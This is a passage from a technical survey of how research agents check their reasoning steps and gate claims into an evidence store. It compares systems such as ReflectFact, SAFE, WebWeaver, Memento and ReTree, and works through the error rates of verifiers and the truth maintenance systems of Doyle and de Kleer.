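A match shows only that recall could have produced the answer. The model may still have used the evidence, because its memory and the page may both be right. For the river question, the model might name the engineer both times. When it then has to find a quotation, the best it can offer is a sentence that credits him with the structure, which gives the model or a separate verifier a good chance to notice the mistake. If the model names the architect both times, it can easily find the quotation, and the false alarm has added two calls.

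The method misses errors where the model misreads the page and gives an answer it would never have given from memory. It applies the most scrutiny to well-known facts, although the model is least likely to be wrong about those.

ReflectFact, a system for judging whether claims are true, also reviews steps that involve no evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to replace the phrase "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with a title. It put in *War Dogs*, which deleted the year. The system needed to check that year, because it did not match the film's release. To catch such errors, the same model reviews each step with a reminder that it is part of a fact-checking task and must report any inconsistency. If it finds one, it redoes the step.

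ReflectFact beat the strongest of ten competing methods by 3.3 F1 points on HOVER and 2.8 on EX-FEVER, two sets of multi-hop claims. Zhao and colleagues supplied all the necessary evidence, so the result doesn't show how the system would perform when the search for evidence is poor. The review of steps also relies on their assumption that models verify better than they generate, which other studies give reasons to doubt.

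### Self-feedback and SAFE

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) compares a model that checks its own steps with one that gets feedback from a trained checker. In each turn, the model writes one step, which should state a single fact from a single passage. The checker reads the question, ten passages and the chain so far, then returns the type of error, an explanation, and advice on what to do next. For a false first step in the river chain, it might return "contradicted", "the page names him as engineer", and "find who designed the building". The model can retry a step up to three times, and the chain can have at most ten steps.

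The checker is Qwen3-8B, trained on about 11,500 examples. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, made most of them by inserting errors of known types into sound chains. The set also includes 848 examples drawn from mistakes that an earlier version of the checker had handled badly, and adding these raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

The table averages five models over three sets of multi-hop questions:

| Feedback | Exact match | Right according to a model judge |
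|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 76.7% |
| From the model itself | 52.4% | 75.2% |
| From the trained checker | 60.1% | 85.1% |

It is safer to call self-feedback unreliable than harmful, as Kwon and colleagues describe it. By the judge's count, it lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 5.6 points for four of the five models but raised it by 7.7 points for the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B. It also raised the average share of exact matches. In one case, a model placed Lake Eden in New York because a passage mentioned a hamlet there called Eden, and then approved its own step, although another passage put the lake in Alberta.

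The trained checker raised all five models' scores to between 84% and 86%, although they had started 14 points apart. This suggests that much of the reasoning comes from the checker's advice, which goes beyond verification when it specifies which two facts to compare next.

Kwon and colleagues also report that 59% of errors occurred in the first three steps, which they take as a reason to check early. But their questions usually need only two to four facts, so the first three steps often make up most of the chain.

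### SAFE's audit of the benchmarks

Before testing, Kwon and colleagues checked whether the questions could be answered from their accompanying passages. They had gpt-oss-120b turn the passages into triples and look for an unbroken path from the question to the reference answer. The model found no such path for 3.1% of HotpotQA's validation questions, 7.2% of 2WikiMultihopQA's and 14.2% of MuSiQue's. The researchers read 150 of these rejected questions and judged only 2% to be sound. Most of the others lacked a necessary fact. One asks for the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*, and the passages describe her as Palestinian, but the reference answer is Lebanon. In another, the painter Lorenzo Costa the Elder is confused with his grandson of the same name.

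Such questions also make poor training data for a checker. Adding 5,300 examples based on rejected questions lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 81.1%.

The results above come only from questions that passed the audit, so SAFE would probably score lower on the full benchmarks. One large model audited the questions, taught the checker and judged the answers, so any blind spot it has could affect all three.

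### Feedback on a whole report

Users often ask research agents to revise their long reports. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these revisions help. The study ran three models in the same agent framework on 50 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark with expert-written criteria for each task. After the first report, the agent either reviewed its own work without guidance or received feedback on how it had done its research. Agents that received feedback then got a second round.

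The table gives scores out of 100:

| Model | First report | After self-reflection | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Self-reflection changed the score by −0.5 to +2.4 points, while one round of feedback added 8 to 15. Sabharwal and colleagues cite earlier work that also found that language models in general have more trouble finding their errors than correcting them.

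The feedback describes gaps in the research without supplying the missing facts. On a task about detecting deepfakes, for example, GPT-4.1 received feedback that its account of regulation read like a policy summary and needed to draw on the legislation. The next report cited the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and its compliance date, and the score rose from 50 to 79. On a task about the finances of CME Group, an exchange operator, the feedback recommended using quarterly filings. The agent couldn't find one of the figures it needed and lost some that it had got right before, and its score fell from 14 to 10.

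But this feedback came from the scoring criteria. A model compared the criteria the report had met with those it had missed, read the judge's explanations, and wrote advice that was not supposed to repeat the criteria. The agent was then scored against the same criteria. A deployed system has no such list, so its checker would have to find the gaps unaided and would give worse advice. The gain of 8 to 15 points shows what these agents can do with very good feedback, but it is little evidence of how to produce that feedback.

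### What a rewrite loses

The study uses two rates to describe a revision. The incorporation rate is the share of unmet criteria that the new report meets. The regression rate is the share of met criteria that the new report no longer meets:

incorporation rate = newly met / previously unmet

regression rate = newly lost / previously met

A revision can reduce the total number of criteria met even when the share of unmet criteria it fixes (the incorporation rate) is higher than the share of met criteria it breaks, because the two rates have different denominators. In the second round, GPT-4.1 met 219 of 806 previously unmet criteria (27.2%) but lost 281 of the 1,192 it had already met (23.6%).

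If both rates stayed the same from round to round, a report would drift towards the level at which gains and losses cancel out. With an incorporation rate i and a regression rate g, that level is i / (i + g). The second round of feedback fits this pattern:

| Model | Criteria met before | i | g | i / (i + g) | Criteria met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.8% | 27.5% | 18.6% | 59.6% | 58.1% |
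| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 27.2% | 23.6% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.7% | 31.5% | 9.0% | 77.9% | 72.4% |

GPT-4.1 was already above its level, so another round made the report worse. DeepSeek's advantage is almost entirely in how little it loses.

The losses seem to come from rewriting rather than from the feedback, because agents that only reflected on their work lost 13 to 16% of the criteria they had met, about as much as agents that got a first round of feedback. The framework rewrites the whole report each time. Sabharwal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's third report kept 27% of the sources cited in its second and under 2% of its five-word sequences. DeepSeek's kept 54% of the sources and 27% of the sequences, though by then it was using over four million input tokens per task. With only three models, this is weak evidence that keeping more text prevents losses, but it is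 what one would expect. Some of the apparent losses may be noise in the judging.

CheckRLM changes a few words, SAFE repeats one step, and these agents rewrite everything. Changing a few words isn't always enough. For example, replacing the engineer's name with the architect's would leave the engineer's birthplace in the next line. The planner has to redo the false step and whatever depends on it, and keep the rest. Provenance helps identify which steps depend on the false one.

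### When the search finds nothing

SAFE and ReflectFact had all the evidence they needed from the start, but an agent that searches the web may find no page that names the architect. Retrying the step then achieves little. The planner can use StepGap's labels, described earlier, to decide whether to withdraw a claim or search for a missing link, but a new search can fail too.

*REAP* (2025), a system for multi-hop questions, handles this by revising its plan. It keeps a list of sub-tasks and a list of facts found so far. After each retrieval, one component extracts answers and partial clues from the results, and another uses them to judge progress and revise the remaining sub-tasks. For example, a page about building B might mention that its architect also designed the town hall next door, without naming him. A planner that can revise its sub-tasks would then look up the town hall to find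 his name, while one that only rewords its query would not use the clue.

Replanning can also introduce errors, because each new route brings in new claims that need checking as much as the ones they replace. For example, the page about the town hall might credit a different architect, or the clue might have been about another building.

### False alarms and wrong sources

In a loop, a false alarm makes the planner revise a step that was true, and the revision may be false. As before, b is the share of false steps, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of true steps that it flags. Suppose that a revision repairs a false step with probability r and ruins a true one with probability h. The loop reduces the number of false steps only if

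b · c · r > (1 − b) · f · h

The grader from the earlier example catches 90% of false steps and flags 10% of true ones. If 60% of repairs succeed and 5% of steps are false, the loop helps as long as fewer than 28% of revisions to true steps make them false. If only 1% of steps are false, the limit drops to about 5%. A checker that helps a weak planner can therefore harm a strong one, so developers should test the checker again after improving the planner.

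In these terms, the incorporation rate is c · r and the regression rate is f · h. Rewriting a whole report effectively sets f to 1, because it opens every true statement to revision, flagged or not.

A checker can also introduce errors by accurately following a source that is wrong. If the only page about building B wrongly names the engineer as its designer, CheckRLM will replace a correct name with the engineer's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on one knowledge base and can't resolve conflicts between several. ReflectFact requires quotations, so its answers also tend to follow the page.

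ReflectFact produces a useful warning when the answer from memory differs from the answer from the page, because either the model has learned something or the page is wrong. But it accepts the page's answer without further checks. A more cautious system would look for a second source before acting on that answer, at least for claims that many later steps depend on.

### When to stop

Some feedback loops keep retrying without settling on an answer. When Kwon and colleagues allowed more retries, the self-feedback system rose to an average of nearly 60 model calls per question with no meaningful gain in accuracy, while SAFE stayed below 15. In one case, the question was about the population of Tucson, but the model's feedback was to look up Phoenix instead. The passages did not give Phoenix's population, so the next feedback was to consult outside sources, which the model had no means of doing.

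A limit on retries prevents this, and it also reduces the chance that a false claim gets through by luck. Suppose the checker passes 10% of false claims, and the planner can't find the architect and keeps proposing wrong names. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one wrong name passes is 34% after four attempts (1 − 0.9⁴) and 65% after ten. A loop that runs until something passes will therefore often end with a false claim. If instead the checker always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, the loop will run until it reaches its limit.

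SAFE allows three retries and ten steps. More retries brought little or no improvement, and raising the step limit to 13 increased accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.7%. Those limits suit questions that need only a few facts and are supplied with the relevant passages. An agent that makes dozens of searches would need higher limits and probably a rule based on progress, such as stopping when two searches in a row return no new documents.

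For whole reports, Sabharwal and colleagues suggest that another round helps mainly when the current report is poor. Of the 21 tasks on which GPT-4.1 improved in the second round, 14 had scored below 50, compared with 4 of the 27 on which it got worse. Part of this is chance, because a report that scored badly through bad luck will tend to score better next time whatever the agent does. A deployed system also can't calculate this score without the scoring criteria. It would be safer to keep the old report and accept only the changes that fix a specific gap.

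When a system reaches its retry limit, accepting the last attempt is the worst choice, because the checker has just rejected it. If no source names the architect after three retries, the system should mark the claim as unresolved and look for a way to identify the river that doesn't depend on that claim. If there is none, it should give no answer.

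## Deciding what enters the evidence store

As the opening section showed, models can fail to use facts that are still in their context. The simplest way to keep a checked claim is to leave it in the chain and use a model with a longer context window, but this is not always reliable.

An evidence store lets a model read only the entries it needs for its next step. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *WebWeaver*, tested this with a research agent that collects about 67,000 tokens of evidence per report. They compared a writer that had all the evidence in its context with one that fetched only the evidence for the section it was writing. Both writers used Claude Sonnet 4, whose context could hold all the evidence. With fetching, citation accuracy (the share of citations that support the statements they accompany) rose from 86.7% to 92.1%, and the reports' insight score rose from 42.7 to 49.5.

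A store also lets the system reject claims. The benefit depends on how well the gate separates good claims from bad ones, and partly on the form of the entries.

### What an entry contains

For the river question, the entry for the corrected step 1 could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | [The architect's name] designed building B. |
| Source | The page about building B, with its address and the date the system read it |
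| Passage | The sentence that credits the architect with the design and the engineer with the structure |
| Date and scope | The building as first completed, not later extensions |
| Derived from | No earlier entry |

The claim has to make sense outside the chain, so "he designed it" is too vague. It should also be a single claim, so that the system can accept or withdraw it without affecting others. If the whole sentence from the page is kept, a later check can show that the engineer had a different role. *MemArbiter* (2026), a memory system for agents, similarly stores one piece of information per item, along with its source, the entities it concerns and the scope in which it applies.

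Recording the date each entry refers to prevents false conflicts. Two entries can give different populations for a town and both be right if they refer to different years. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audit agent memories and count a later change as an update rather than a contradiction.

The last field lists the earlier entries that a claim rests on, so the entry for the architect's birthplace would list the entry above. The field shows what to recheck when an entry fails. It also keeps the system from counting the same evidence twice, since a claim that the planner derives from an entry is not further evidence for that entry.

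### Four designs compared

Existing systems differ in what they store and in when, if ever, they check it.

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ewe, a system that stores passages and corrections in a memory. As the model writes a long answer, Ewe regularly searches for passages relevant to the latest sentence, and a fact-checker compares the sentence's claims with search results. If a claim is false, Ewe deletes the sentence, adds the correcting evidence to the memory and has the model rewrite it. New items replace the oldest ones.

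With Llama-3.1-70B, Ewe scored between 0.9 and 5.9 points higher on VeriScore across four sets of questions than the same model with ten passages retrieved at the start. VeriScore is higher when an answer contains many claims that search results support. But Ewe's fact-checker uses VeriScore's own models, so Ewe rewrites sentences until they pass a check very similar to the one used to score it. Human annotators agreed with VeriScore about as well on Ewe's sentences (kappa 0.65) as on the comparison system's (0.61), which is somewhat reassuring, though the comparison rests on only 95 judgements.

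A smaller test on 50 prompts suggests that the stored corrections account for only part of Ewe's gain over retrieval at the start, which scored 72.5. Ewe scored 73.0 when the model had to rewrite flagged sentences without seeing any corrections, and 74.8 with the best form of feedback. The memory could also hold a list of false claims with an instruction to avoid them, but the model sometimes repeated such a claim and added a note that it was not factual. A system that records refused claims should therefore keep that record out of the planner's context.

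*Micro-Macro Retrieval* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes M2R, which stores short facts under keys. The model saves facts as it reasons, then fetches each one just before writing the part of the answer that needs it. On MuSiQue, a 7-billion-parameter M2R model got 24.1% of answers exactly right, against 22.3% for ReSearch, which searches but has no store. When the model received all its saved facts at once instead of fetching them, it got 23.4%. Much of the small gain therefore does not depend on fetching. On average, M2R added less than 10% to the time taken.

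In training, M2R earns a reward when its saved facts match the reference answer. On the river question, this would reward saving the river but not the architect's name, even though an error in the name causes the drift. Feng and colleagues don't describe any check on a fact when the trained model saves it.

Memento, from Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, goes furthest in giving its facts a fixed form. A language model turns the question into a query in Prolog, a logic programming language. For the river question, the query might be:

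```
designed(X, building_B), born_in(X, Y), runs_through(Z, Y)
```

The system works through the parts in order. If a part contains an unknown, the system prompts the model for the value and stores the answer as a fact. Otherwise, it prompts the model to check whether the statement is true and stores the statement only if the answer is yes. Prolog then finds the final answer from the stored facts.

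Wan and colleagues tested this on PhantomWiki, a set of questions that take up to nine steps and concern invented people, so a model cannot answer from memory. With 500 people and documents retrieved for each part of the query, Memento had an F1 of 81.4, compared with 38.2 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning with retrieval. Memento scored only 56.0 when the model had the whole collection in its context, which is further evidence that retrieving what each step needs works better than providing a longer context.

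The method can hurt performance on short questions. With the relevant passages supplied, its F1 on HotpotQA was 58.3, compared with 76.9 for ordinary reasoning. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Memento with retrieval scored 50.2, the same as the model scored with no documents, so it is hard to know whether a stored fact came from a document or from the model's memory.

When Wan and colleagues ran the model's queries on a database of true PhantomWiki facts, the answers were almost perfect. The model planned well, and the errors came from the facts it stored. Memento does little to catch those errors on a question like the one about the river, because each part of that query contains an unknown. If the model named the wrong engineer, the system would store the name without checking it, and Prolog would use valid logic to derive the wrong river. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported facts can enter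 the database and that the system cannot recover from a failed step.

In WebWeaver, one model picks promising search results and extracts quotations and figures from the web pages to store as evidence. The planner cites each piece of evidence by number in an outline, which it revises as more evidence comes in, and the writer uses those numbers to fetch the evidence. Citation accuracy was still much lower with weaker models, falling from 92.1% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 75.7% with Qwen3-235B and 25.3% with Qwen3-30B.

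| System | What it stores | What checks it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Ewe | Passages and corrections | A fact-checker tests the draft during writing, but passages enter if they are relevant |
| M2R | Short facts saved by the model | In training, a comparison with the reference answer. In use, nothing |
| Memento | Facts in logical form | The same model, and only for statements with no unknowns |
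| WebWeaver | Quotations and figures from web pages | A model selects them for relevance as they arrive |

None of the four compares every stored claim with its source, so their results show how a store can help a model but not how well claims are screened before they enter it.

### The gate as a classifier

A gate decides which candidate claims to store, and it can err by admitting false claims or refusing correct ones. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) measures the first error with the contamination rate, the share of stored claims that are false, and the second with admission recall, the share of correct candidates that the gate admits.

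Suppose 1,000 claims arrive and 80% of them are true. The gate admits 95% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, so the store receives 760 true claims and 60 false ones. About 93% of it is true. If a chain draws five entries and their errors are independent, all five are true about 68% of the time (0.927⁵). In general, if b is the share of candidates that are false, c the share of those that the gate refuses and f the share of true candidates that it refuses, then

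share of the store that is true = (1 − b)(1 − f) / ((1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c))

| Gate | True claims admitted | False claims admitted | Share of store that is true | Five entries all true | Five true claims all admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 80% | 33% | 100% |
| Lax | 95% | 70% | 84% | 43% | 77% |
| As in the example | 95% | 30% | 93% | 68% | 77% |
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 97% | 86% | 33% |

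The lax gate is barely better than no gate. The strict gate keeps the store accurate, but a chain that needs five specific facts will find them all there only a third of the time. This matters less if the planner can search again, because refusing a true claim then causes some delay rather than losing the fact. As with step graders, the figures depend on what share of the candidate claims are false.

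In practice, errors are not independent, because one misread page can produce several false entries. This clustering makes it more likely that any given five entries are all true, but it also means that false entries may appear to confirm each other.

A gate can do more than admit or refuse. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests a gate for agents that share a memory. The gate shares a claim if every check passes, requests evidence if there is nothing to check, and otherwise leaves the claim with the agent that proposed it. *MemGuard* (2026), which stores lessons from finished tasks, requires each lesson to have a score of at least 0.70 and a confidence of at least 0.60, and the verifier rechecks highly uncertain cases. Both designs allow for the "unknown" verdict that the feedback loop needs.

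### What verifiers admit in practice

Liu and Zhao tested verifiers on 400 memories that language models had written from long conversations. They could determine the correct label for 391 of the memories. The conversations supported 313 of these (80%, the same share as in the example) and did not support the other 78.

Three models acted as the gate under three conditions. In the first, they judged each memory from the passages its writer had cited. The second added up to 12 passages from the earlier conversation, and the third also added a list of everything the memory asserted. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

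| Verifier | What it had | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories admitted | Share of store supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Cited passages | 84.6% | 90.4% | 81% |
| | More passages | 80.8% | 90.1% | 82% |
| | More passages and list | 76.9% | 90.7% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cited passages | 66.7% | 83.7% | 83% |
| | More passages | 76.9% | 97.1% | 84% |
| | More passages and list | 59.0% | 93.9% | 86% |
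| Llama-3.3-70B | Cited passages | 83.3% | 94.6% | 82% |
| | More passages | 89.7% | 97.4% | 81% |
| | More passages and list | 88.5% | 97.4% | 82% |

Without a gate, 80% of the entries in the store would be supported. The gates raised this to between 81% and 86%, so the chance that five entries are all supported rises from 33% to between 35% and 48%. All of these gates are closer to the lax gate in the example than to the one that admits 30% of false claims.

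The extra passages mainly helped the gates keep good memories. The cited passages were insufficient for nearly half of the memories, but in about 60% of those cases the wider conversation supported the memory. A gate that reads only the cited passages will therefore often treat a supported but poorly cited claim as unsupported. To prevent this, each entry should include every passage needed to support its claim. However, the extra passages also made Gemma and Llama more likely to admit unsupported memories.

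Simply asking a model whether a claim is supported is unreliable. Without a tuned threshold, Qwen admitted 96 to 99% of the unsupported memories. A good score on constructed tests doesn't guarantee good performance on real memories either. Gemma caught 94% of the unsupported relations in a set that Liu and Zhao built, but it admitted at least 59% of the real unsupported memories.

A search agent may get better results, partly because these memories condense many turns of personal conversation, while a claim from a web page often rests on one sentence. The verifiers were also open models of moderate size. With only 78 unsupported memories, each one moves the rate by 1.3 points, so small differences between rows mean little. Two model instances labeled the memories and a third settled disagreements, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of the labels.

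### How plausible facts hide a false combination

Many of the false memories that pass the gate combine true details. In one conversation in the audit, Tim says he is learning the violin. In answer to a separate question, he says he has been playing the piano for about four months. In the stored memory, he has been learning the violin for about four months. A gate that checks each detail separately will miss this error, because every detail appears in the conversation.

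The same thing could happen at step 1 of the river chain. One page says the engineer worked on building B, and another says he designed several buildings in the same city. The claim "The engineer designed building B" doesn't follow from the two pages, even together, but a verifier given both may well accept it.

Valid memories often need evidence from several places, so a gate has to combine evidence from many sources. But several plausible facts can make an unsupported combination look well supported. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox. To isolate the effect, they built 70 groups of examples, each with a valid and an invalid memory and with the evidence either in one place or spread out. When the evidence was spread out, Qwen rejected only 8.6% of the invalid memories.

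To test whether length alone confused the verifier, the researchers replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length. Acceptance of the invalid memories fell from 65–88%, depending on the checking method, to 0–10%, so the plausible content had misled the verifier.

Splitting a memory into smaller pieces to check it can discard the link that makes it false. Liu and Zhao give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." Checking the move and the job separately leaves the "because" unchecked. When verifiers judged such pieces one by one, Qwen caught 16.5% of unsupported relations, and Gemma and Llama caught none. When they judged the whole memory at once, they caught 61%, 94% and 60%, respectively. An entry that holds a single claim must therefore state any relation it relies on, either within that claim or as a separate claim.

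Listing every assertion avoids this problem, but a longer list can cause valid memories to be rejected. Liu and Zhao added four true and supported statements to the list for each valid memory and left the memory unchanged. Admission should have stayed the same, but it fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama. It hardly changed with Qwen. This is a practical reason to keep entries short, since there is less to check at a time.

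### Errors the memory system adds

Even with a sound gate, the store can contain errors, because the memory system itself extracts, rewrites and retrieves text. *HaluMem* (2025) separately scores what a system extracts from a conversation, how it updates existing entries, and how it answers questions from them. A test of final answers alone wouldn't show which of these steps caused an error. The systems it tested had persistent problems with coverage, accuracy and updating.

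Rewriting stored entries is especially risky, and many systems do it periodically, merging and condensing entries to save space. Liu and Zhao tracked memories through four rounds of rewriting and counted how many misstated when an event happened or whether it was planned, uncertain or complete. With Gemma writing the memories, wrong timing rose from 8.4% of memories to 69.7%, and wrong status from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, both error rates ended above 90%. Other conditions changed between rounds too, so rewriting may not explain the whole rise. A system that condenses its entries should keep the original passages and send each new version through the gate as a new claim.

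Such errors matter because a model tends to rely on its memory. In another test, Liu and Zhao gave a model a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and changed nothing else. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. Leaving the memory out raised it by 93 to 99 points on questions that needed it. These results suggest that wrongly refusing a claim does as much damage as wrongly admitting one when the model cannot look up the missing fact. For a planner that can search, a false entry is more dangerous than a missing one because nothing prompts the planner to look again.

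### Supported is not the same as true

The gate tests only whether a passage supports a claim, so even a perfect gate will admit false claims that a bad source supports. Claims that pass are usually called "verified", which overstates what was tested.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, that search, memory and self-critique do not guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim. They contrast this with formal mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant checks each line of a proof to decide whether it holds. No such program exists for checking who designed a building.

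Errors in sources compound as errors in steps do. If sources are right about 95% of the claims a chain takes from them, then even with a perfect gate, five entries are all true only 77% of the time. The choice of sources also affected Ewe's results. On 50 prompts from each of two sets, adding a large web crawl to Wikipedia raised Ewe's score from 67.9 to 74.8 on one set and lowered it from 55.5 to 53.3 on the other. Because the crawl also covers more topics than Wikipedia, these scores don't show how much of the difference comes from reliability. People can also plant false content where an agent will find it, and a gate that checks only for support will let it in.

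"Supported by this page" would be a more accurate label than "verified", because the planner and anyone who reads the answer could see what the check established. The gate can also require more evidence when a source is weak. A city's building records might be enough to establish the name of a building's architect, while a travel blog would need a second source. If two sources disagree, the store can keep both claims with their sources and mark the question as open.

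A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose each of two pages has a 5% chance of naming the wrong designer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If one page copied the other, both are wrong 5% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence. Pages about a building often repeat the same press release or encyclopedia article, so the source field should also record where a page got its information, if that is given.

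## Correcting the store when evidence changes

An entry can pass the gate and still turn out to be wrong when the planner finds a better source. Replacing the entry has the same weakness as correcting one name in a chain, because whatever rests on the old name stays. Suppose the gate admitted the engineer as the designer of building B, and the planner went on to store a birthplace and a river. A later search finds the city's building records, which name the architect, and the system replaces the first entry:

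| Entry | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of building B | The engineer | The architect |
| Designer's birthplace | Town T | Town T |
| River through the designer's birthplace | River R | River R |

Town T is the engineer's birthplace, so the planner will still give river R as the answer. The store now looks more reliable because its first entry is correct and has a good source. Naming people instead of roles limits the damage, since "the engineer was born in town T" stays true after the correction. But the store would still hold river R as the answer, without recording that this conclusion depended on the wrong name.

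### Truth maintenance systems

Truth maintenance systems, which the opening section mentioned, address this problem. The one that Jon Doyle described in 1979 works alongside a program that draws conclusions. It records a justification for each conclusion, meaning the beliefs or sources that the program directly used. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. Later, de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, proposed a version that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it ultimately rests on. In the river example, the assumptions are the sources that the system has chosen to trust:

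| Belief | Justification (Doyle) | Assumptions (de Kleer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineer designed building B | A web page | {page} |
| 2. The designer was born in town T | Belief 1 and a biography | {page, biography} |
| 3. River R runs through town T | A map | {map} |
| 4. River R is the answer | Beliefs 2 and 3 | {page, biography, map} |

In Doyle's system, belief 1 goes out when the system stops trusting the web page. Belief 2 depends on belief 1, and belief 4 depends on belief 2, so both go out too. Belief 3 has its own source and stays in. A belief that is out may still be true, since the system has only lost its reason to hold it. The system keeps the records, so if the page proves right, the three beliefs come back without another search. River R could also survive the correction if the architect was born in town T too, because belief 2 would then have a second justification.

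Doyle's system keeps a single consistent set of beliefs, so it has to choose between the page and the building records before it can go on. De Kleer removed this restriction. His system can store "the architect designed building B" under the label {records} and keep belief 1 under {page}. It records {page, records} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and withdraws only conclusions that need both. A planner with such a store could look up both men's birthplaces and choose between the sources later. If both birthplaces led to the same river, it would not have to choose. However, n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, so the labels can become unmanageable in a large problem.

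A program can use the same records to decide how far back to go after a contradiction. In a small puzzle with three two-way choices, de Kleer counts 14 demanding calculations for a program that always returns to its most recent choice. It could easily have avoided eight of them, for example by returning to a choice that had contributed to the contradiction. A research agent wastes work in the same way if it rewords its latest search when the mistake was at step 1.

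Both systems need the program to supply an exact justification for every conclusion. A language model does not do this by default, so its store has to get the links between conclusions and their support in some other way.

### ReTree: repairing the step where the error entered

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory*, take the links from the order of events. Their system, ReTree, stores what it finds as a tree and treats everything below a fact as dependent on it. It works like this:

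1. After each search, a model extracts up to six facts and gives the number of the passage that each one came from. The system adds the web address itself, because a model can miscopy one.
2. The system compares the new facts with the five stored facts that are most relevant to them. If there is no contradiction, the new facts form a node below the current one, with a summary of up to 140 words.
3. If a new fact seems to contradict a stored one, a second model call reads the summary and the history of changes to the stored fact. It confirms the correction only if the new fact has better support. The history helps to stop the system from switching back and forth between two values.
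4. The system returns to the node where the refuted fact entered. It replaces the fact and its source, records the change, and rewrites the summary from the corrected evidence.
5. It deletes every node below that one and resumes the search from there.

At each step, the planner reads only the current summary and the five most relevant facts. In the river example, the tree has the engineer at the top, then town T, then river R. When the building records turn up, ReTree replaces the engineer with the architect in the top node and deletes the other two nodes. The planner then searches for the architect's birthplace.

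Two claims contradict each other only if they give incompatible values for the same attribute of the same entity, with the same scope and time. Suppose the store says that the engineer designed building B:

| New claim | What differs | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| The architect was the sole designer of building B | Only the value | Yes |
| The architect designed a building of the same name in another city | Entity | No |
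| A local firm built building B | Attribute | No |
| Another architect designed the east wing | Scope | No |
| Another architect redesigned the building in 2005 | Time | No |

The test matters because a false alarm makes ReTree delete sound work. ReTree can also miss a contradiction if the refuted fact is not among the five it compares. It chooses those five by shared words, so it could leave out an entry that describes the same thing in different words.

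### What ReTree gains and loses

Yang and colleagues tested ReTree on 2,149 questions with Qwen3-8B, allowing at most eight searches per question. One rival system replaced refuted facts in place and left everything else alone. Another kept a single short report that it rewrote after each search, and a third kept the full transcript. GPT-5 judged the answers:

| Question set | ReTree | Replacement in place | Rewritten report | Full transcript |
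|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (125) | 61.6% | 58.4% | 54.4% | 36.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (600) | 50.5% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 36.5% |
| HotpotQA (600) | 50.5% | 48.3% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| FRAMES (824) | 31.8% | 27.9% | 26.0% | 15.8% |
| All (2,149) | 44.0% | 40.4% | 40.9% | 30.1% |

ReTree beats replacement in place by 3.6 points. This is the fairest comparison, because both systems use the same kind of summary, the same limit of five facts and the same conflict detector. But ReTree went back to repair a node in only 9.6 to 17.5% of runs, depending on the question set, and the two systems should behave much alike in the other runs. For repairs to explain the whole lead, the number of answers they corrected minus the number they spoiled would have to be at least 21% of the repaired runs (3.6 / 17.5). That is possible, but Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy for those runs separately, and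 they ran each system only once.

The 13.9-point lead over the full-transcript system is weaker evidence about repair, because that system may have lost mainly by answering too early. On HotpotQA, its longest context averaged about 1,500 characters per question, but runs that reached two searches averaged over 2,800, so most of its runs seem to have stopped after one search.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the passages ReTree cited supported its claims on 600 of the FRAMES questions. Only 44.5% did, compared with 37.7% for the full transcript and 16.8% for the rewritten report. The small model may be part of the problem, since citation accuracy in WebWeaver also fell sharply with weaker models. ReTree does not check each fact against its passage before storing it. Recording the source lets the system recheck the passage later, but if it misreads the passage, its repair can replace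 a correct fact with a false one.

ReTree made 7 to 11% more model calls than replacement in place and used 10 to 13% more tokens. It also discards facts that are still valid, because it treats any fact found after the wrong one as dependent on it. In the four-belief example, ReTree would delete the true statement that river R runs through town T. If the planner had also looked up when building B opened, it would have to look that up again. The loss grows with the length of the chain. If an error entered at step 3 and was found at step 40, ReTree would discard all the work in between, though no run in this study was nearly that long. Yang and colleagues accept the loss because it is safer to repeat a search than to keep a bad conclusion. To discard less, the system would need a record of what each fact actually depends on.

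### Memories tied to their reasons

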